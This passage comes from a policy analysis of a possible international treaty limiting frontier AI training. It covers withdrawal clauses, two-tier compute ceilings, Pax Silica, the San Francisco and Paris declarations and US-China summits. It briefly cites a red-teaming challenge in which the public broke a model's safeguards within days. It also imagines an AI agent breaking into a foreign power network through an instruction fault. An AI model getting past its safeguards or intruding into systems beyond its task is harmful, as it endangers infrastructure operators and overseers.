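| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1985 and 1987) | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
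| START, on nuclear arms (1991) | 15 years, renewable for five | Six months | It expired, as did a successor |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year, or longer during a war | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

Finke gives the NPT's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets it at three. None of the nine treaties defines the conditions under which its members would agree that it had achieved its purpose.

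Finke judges possible conditions for raising an AI limit by four criteria. In order of importance, they are whether a condition accurately reflects the danger, how far it preserves each state's sovereignty, whether members can verify that it has been met, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
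|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit is permanent | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members write later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

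Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for ending restrictions, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke cites an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A fixed date is much easier to check, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run 300 times larger than the MIRI ceiling in the first three months after the limit ended. Raising the limit in steps would avoid this jump.

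Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new international organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the members would then have to accept them. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

Nobody yet knows what the right conditions are, and this plan allows for that. But the limit ends if members cannot agree, so a government that wanted it to end could reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. The MIRI draft has the opposite default, since it lasts indefinitely and either the United States or China could block any relaxation. A state that feared AI would prefer the MIRI rule, while one that feared being trapped would prefer Finke's.

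Finke would also let a member leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. At the fastest pace so far, construction would take about four months, so a member that gave notice as soon as work began would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites had notice periods of four months or less.

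The derivation assumes a limit high enough that reaching it takes a large new data centre, so it would not suit the MIRI ceiling, which 1,000 H100s could exceed in a month. A short notice period also gives the remaining members less time to respond to a country that leaves. If the country already had chips and needed three months to train a frontier model, it could have one seven months after giving notice. The MIRI draft would require 12 months' notice, but an outsider could build a data centre and train its model in that time, so no single notice period deals well with both dangers.

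### How exit clauses work in practice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1993, after the IAEA asked for a special inspection, North Korea announced that it would leave, then suspended the decision one day before it took effect. It resumed its withdrawal in January 2003, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and claimed that it had only one day of notice left. Many governments have never accepted that it left lawfully. The legal dispute did not stop its weapons programme, and the Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

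North Korea built up the means to make a bomb while it was a member of the NPT, and the treaty did not require it to give them up when it left. The MIRI draft tries to fix this by requiring a departing country to use its 12 months of notice to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. The country would still face possible attack if it later pursued superintelligence. These terms might work for a small country that depended on imports, but a government leaving to build frontier AI would have little reason to comply, and nobody could easily force the United States or China to do so.

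The ABM Treaty shows how a leading power can leave a treaty without breaking its rules. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against long-range missiles, so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear exchange. Either could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Russia objected but could not prevent the withdrawal, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

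An American president could leave an AI treaty in the same way by citing progress in a third country. The NPT survived North Korea's departure because almost every other state stayed. An AI treaty built around the United States and China would probably collapse if either left.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was fairly successful. That treaty is an odd example, since Japan ended it by giving notice. Omitting the clause would also not reliably keep a state in the treaty, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a government might still argue that members had meant to allow withdrawal, or that circumstances had fundamentally changed.

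### Who decides when the lower tier may advance

The leading countries in a two-tier treaty have good reasons to keep telling other members to wait, because their lead brings them military power and customers. The NPT's 25-year term gave countries without nuclear weapons rare leverage in 1995, when members had to decide whether to extend the treaty. They agreed to make it permanent in return for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests and efforts towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban has still not entered into force and the Middle East zone does not exist, but because the treaty is now permanent, these countries can no longer press for either by threatening to withhold renewal.

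A two-tier AI treaty would be less stable, because a fixed compute ceiling would not hold the lower tier's capabilities constant. Suppose Brazil agreed to stay below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP while American companies had no limit. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 66 times that much compute. Brazil could legally build a model equal to GPT-5 after 3.8 years if the compute needed to do so fell threefold a year, or after 1.8 years if it fell tenfold. But Brazil would still fall further behind the American companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate American runs would grow more than 400-fold in 3.8 years.

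To stop Brazil from reaching even GPT-5's level, the leaders would have to keep cutting its allowance while their own models grew. Few governments would accept that in advance. The leaders might do better to agree to a timetable for allowing others the older abilities, since they could not deny these for long and might gain members by conceding them. A timetable makes more sense for hacking skills, which defenders can prepare for, than for help with biological weapons.

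One rule would automatically raise the lower tier's ceiling to whatever the leaders had used two years earlier, unless an independent body found a specific danger. The leaders would then have to justify each delay. Another rule would let countries advance when they could show adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to accept a similar condition before each increase in their models' abilities. Between countries, this rule would be fair only if someone other than the leaders judged the safeguards, because the leaders could always judge a rival's safeguards inadequate.

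A common-limit treaty does not entirely avoid the problem. In the MIRI draft, Brazil could recommend a higher limit, but only the United States and China could approve it. But both would be bound by the same limit as Brazil, so they would have their own reasons to raise it once they thought it safe.

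## What governments have agreed so far

No international agreement sets a limit on frontier AI. Governments have agreed on narrower matters, such as protecting supply chains, testing models and talking to each other in a crisis. The most developed arrangement is Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain partnership that excludes China. The United States and China also hold their own talks, and they took some small steps at two summits in autumn 2026.

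### How Pax Silica grew

Seven countries signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* names nine founders, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, and Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven signatories. Part of the difference comes from counting countries that took part in the launch but signed later, such as the Netherlands, which signed in June 2026 according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

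India joined the partnership early in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some commentators saw it as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, though the State Department had always presented it as more about AI than chips.

Ten more countries, including Argentina and Germany, signed the Pax Silica declaration at a second summit on 25 June 2026, bringing the total to over 20, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The EU joined as a body the same day (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

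Nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration at the June summit in favour of pro-growth AI policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The figure of about 35 in some reports refers to this declaration, not to Pax Silica, which many of the signatories did not join. The State Department's draft letter of August 2026 against rival initiatives was meant for these 35 countries, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). Washington was therefore preparing to ask even countries outside the partnership to choose between its coalition and China's.

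Taiwan, whose cooperation would matter most to a chip embargo, had only guest status, according to Elcano Royal Institute.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to the State Department announcement cited in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relying on the Financial Times, incorrectly counted nine.

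More signatories may follow. Washington expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, according to Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). On 25 November the Chinese press still described the signatories as the United States and nine partners.

The declaration concerns "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. It therefore applies to today's AI industry and not only to systems far beyond human ability. The signatories agreed to protect two kinds of assets:

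- sensitive technologies, meaning goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage;
- critical infrastructure, such as ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that manage supply chains.

The first category is broad enough to include almost everything a non-proliferation treaty would control, from lithography machines to model weights. But as Guancha points out, the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration did not agree on a common list of controlled items or on binding export rules. Each government still decides for itself what is sensitive. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group at least share detailed lists, so an exporter in any member country can look up whether a particular pump or valve needs a licence.

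The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of national policies, which leaves each country to act under its own laws. If Singapore let through a shipment of chips that American officials thought would end up in China, those officials could complain or use American export controls, as they could have done without the declaration.

The ten governments proposed five working groups. Two would promote AI, one through "pro-innovation" policy and the other through wider use in important industries. The other three would deal with supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbours" and security hubs, and the security of the technology itself. Those three could do some of the groundwork for a treaty, such as agreeing on which goods to track, but they would coordinate policy rather than carry out inspections.

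The membership also lacks several of the countries that an embargo would need most. Belfield says the chip supply chain depends on four allies. Two of them, Japan and South Korea, signed on 15 November, but Taiwan and the Netherlands did not. Of the five countries that American rules now single out as likely to divert chips, only Singapore signed.

### Money and cargo checks

In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent. At their 2026 rate, the five American companies with the largest AI budgets spend that much in about three hours. The fund might attract private investors to a mine or a factory, but it could not compensate a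 country for giving up frontier AI.

The nearest thing to verification is a cargo-checking scheme that is to begin in Panama. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, announced it in June as Pax Pass, according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). In August the State Department invited bids, offering up to $50 million, for a platform that would confirm the identity of shipments cryptographically, use AI to pick out risky ones and speed the rest through customs. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no public record that the department had chosen a contractor.

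If the platform works, officials could check that a shipment of AI servers matched its paperwork and had not changed hands on the way. They would not learn what happened to the servers after delivery, which is when front companies resell them. Panama is also an odd place to start if the aim is to stop smuggling to China, because prosecutors have traced smuggled chips through Southeast Asia.

Members get faster customs clearance, investment and a closer relationship with Washington, but no guaranteed supply of chips or models. Britain, a member since the launch, could not get an exemption when the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

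### Objections from Europe and China

The European Commission did not sign in San Francisco because it had no mandate. Member states had not authorised it to negotiate until 11 November, and they had still not fully agreed among themselves. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that member states objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and a possible loss of control over their own regulation.

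The vague definitions were the more serious problem. According to Guancha, some European governments feared that the United States could use loose terms such as "sensitive technologies" to press them into new restrictions whenever it liked, and they wanted objective criteria. They remembered that the AI Diffusion Rule had put some EU members in a lower class than others. The argument over "superintelligence" was partly legal, since the EU's AI Act regulates "artificial intelligence" and a second term might have caused confusion. The signatories settled it by adding a footnote saying that for some participants the two terms mean the same thing.

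European governments hesitated over a text with no inspections, quotas or penalties, so they would read a binding treaty much more closely. A precise list of controlled goods would probably reassure them more than general language about trust.

The declaration does not mention China, but the Chinese government saw itself as the target. On 16 November a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles or divide the field by ideology. Nine days later, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, accused the United States of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". It predicted that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and make the signatories' own companies lose customers.

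The prediction about costs is reasonable, since China is a big market and the main processor of many critical minerals. The newspaper also complained that a few countries cannot define and limit AI governance for everyone. Beijing might find that argument awkward later, because it would apply equally to a treaty run jointly by the United States and China.

### The Washington summit

Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in late September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They made no major breakthroughs. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the White House described the AI channel as a dialogue on both risks and benefits, with a further exchange due in November.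 The two countries also agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

An incident channel could be useful even without any limit on AI. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network because of a fault in its instructions. The Chinese government might mistake the break-in for an American attack. A quick message explaining the fault, with technical details Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation.

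Governments can set up a channel without promising to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not promise to notify each other of accidental or unexplained nuclear incidents until 1971. A similar promise for AI would have to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it, and cover accidents inside private companies, which a government may not hear about for weeks. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about their accidents, as governments would about their military systems.

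The hotline came five years before the NPT opened for signature, so small steps of this kind can lead to larger ones, but they do not have to. The two governments could run an incident channel for decades without ever discussing who else should have the technology.

### The Shenzhen meetings

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the main result on AI public in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

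The broader rule would bar a drone from choosing and firing at a target on its own, but the narrower one probably would not, since a single drone strike is hardly a major military action. It also matters what "involved" means, because an officer who approves a hundred AI recommendations an hour is involved in all of them but has little time to consider each one. The understanding goes further than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would be very hard to verify, because nobody outside a military command can see whether a person or a program gave the order.

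Vladimir Putin joined the two presidents for a meeting in Shenzhen, where they issued a joint declaration. Its four points, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined oil, limits on international courts, and nuclear weapons. The three promised a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but did not mention AI.

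Nothing reported from either summit would stop frontier AI from spreading to third countries or non-state groups. The San Francisco Declaration comes closer, because its signatories want to keep sensitive technology from hostile actors, a phrase that could cover terrorist groups as well as governments. But it has no rule on what they may supply to countries that are neither partners nor enemies, which make up most of the world.

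### The Paris Declaration

Ten days before the Shenzhen meetings, a different group of nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Neither the American nor the Chinese government took part, nor did any Chinese company.

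The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of tests and results, and faster sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. These commitments resemble the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, except that they include no power to pause a project.

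The signatories acknowledged the danger of people stripping the safeguards from a model, but they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open weights. A ban on open release was never likely, because Mistral and Hugging Face were among the signatories.

Only Japan and the United Kingdom signed both the Paris and the San Francisco declarations. One group of governments is working on how to test frontier AI and another on how to guard its supply chain, and a non-proliferation treaty would need both.

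| Part of a treaty | What it would need | San Francisco Declaration | US–China understandings | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The leading developers and the main chip suppliers | Ten countries on the day of signing, without China, Taiwan or the Netherlands | The United States and China | Nine governments and nine companies, without the American or Chinese government |
| Controlled items | A precise list of chips, machines, models or training runs | Broad categories with no common list | None, though humans must take part in military decisions | None |
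| Spread to others | Rules on what members may supply, and to whom | Protection against hostile actors, through national law | No restriction announced | Concern about misuse, but no limit on supply |
| Verification | Registers, inspections and monitoring | None, with cargo checks planned in Panama | None announced | Independent evaluation of models where appropriate |
| Penalties | Agreed responses to violations | None beyond national law | None announced | None |
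| Benefits | Reliable access to chips, models or protection | Investment, easier trade and closer ties | Warnings in a crisis | Shared test results and alerts |
| Exit | Notice and conditions for leaving | A government can simply stop cooperating | The same | The same |

The American and Chinese understandings are the emptiest column, yet they are the only ones that include both leading powers.

### What each side wants

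In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants both to limit what China can obtain and to cooperate with it. Pursuing both aims is diplomatically difficult, but there is a practical reason to combine them. ABC News reports that he warned Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk".

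Suppose the American lead is seven months, the average since 2023. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept their present pace, China would gain half a month every month and catch up after 14 months. If tighter controls also cut the Chinese pace by a quarter, catching up would take 28 months. Limits on China would therefore allow a longer slowdown but not an indefinite one, which is why Amodei also needs an agreement. This rough estimate doesn't account for how much Chinese developers learn from American models. If those models improved more slowly, China would have less to copy and the lead might last longer.

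Other American companies were moving in the same direction. Sam Altman slowed OpenAI's development that month, saying, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." OpenAI also called for secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share warnings. The channel agreed at the Washington summit a few days later fits that request fairly well.

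China's position varies by speaker. The experts quoted in the Global Times treated the American debate about slowing AI development as another attempt to contain China. Xi was more conciliatory in Washington, where he said that AI must always remain "under human control". His statement commits China to very little, but it gives negotiators a phrase that both sides have accepted in some form.

The American administration has made clear that it does not want to slow down. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict with the understanding on military decisions, which in his view had "nothing to do with competition". Judging by that remark, Washington will sign rules that do not reduce its lead, and a ceiling on training would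 reduce it a great deal.

Most of the analysts who spoke to ABC News thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also professed the value of AI in global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Others expected modest steps that might lead to deeper ties as AI spreads. The analysts who spoke to CBS News valued the new working groups because the groups could keep disputes from escalating. Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful about a real slowdown if the United States is ready to put pressure on China first.

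The sceptics have been right more often so far. Still, a deal to keep dangerous models from terrorists would require each government to give up less than any limit on itself would, and analysts told ABC News that AI-assisted terrorism could endanger both countries. The Security Council's 2004 resolution on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would be an obvious template. A serious rule would also have to cover open-weight models, which would be difficult.

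Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A bloc against China or a pact with it

Members of a supplier bloc agree among themselves to keep technology from a rival. They do not need the rival's consent, and they accept no limit on their own AI. A pact that included China might control the same chips, but it would have to limit both sides or compensate China for accepting less, and each side would have to admit the other's inspectors.

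Some Cold War agreements on export controls excluded the rival power, and others included it. From 1949 to 1994 Western governments coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through an informal committee called CoCom. The Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union from its first meetings in 1975, so a government that the Western suppliers had turned down could not easily buy the same equipment from Moscow. Pax Silica is much closer to CoCom. It leaves China free to supply anyone the United States refuses, as far as China's limited chip production allows.

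CoCom's controls on Western exports of computers and machine tools did not prevent the United States and the Soviet Union from negotiating the NPT and the ABM Treaty, so countries can restrict exports to a rival and still make treaties with it. But the Soviet Union already had its own nuclear weapons, which the controls could not take away. An AI treaty would ration the same chips that the United States and its partners withhold from China, so China would be negotiating over something the other side was already denying it.

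Pax Silica could still help a treaty. Customs officers in different countries would get used to sharing information about chips, and the working groups might eventually produce the common list that is missing now. Controls that slow China's progress would also make an American pause less risky.

The United States could also offer to relax those controls in return for Chinese limits, as Goldstein and Salib propose. But neither Bessent's talk of keeping the lead nor the draft letter's demand that governments choose sides suggests that the United States is willing to make that trade.

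The partnership's purpose is another obstacle. Helberg calls it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", and said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Many of its members joined for investment and faster growth. If the United States later agreed on a training ceiling with China, it would have to ask those governments to enforce limits on an industry it had encouraged them to build.

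On balance, Pax Silica as it stands in December 2026 probably makes a pact with China harder to reach but easier to enforce. The United States has not stated what China would have to do for the restrictions to end, such as accepting inspections of its largest data centres. Stating this could make a pact less difficult to reach, and the United States would give up little by doing so.
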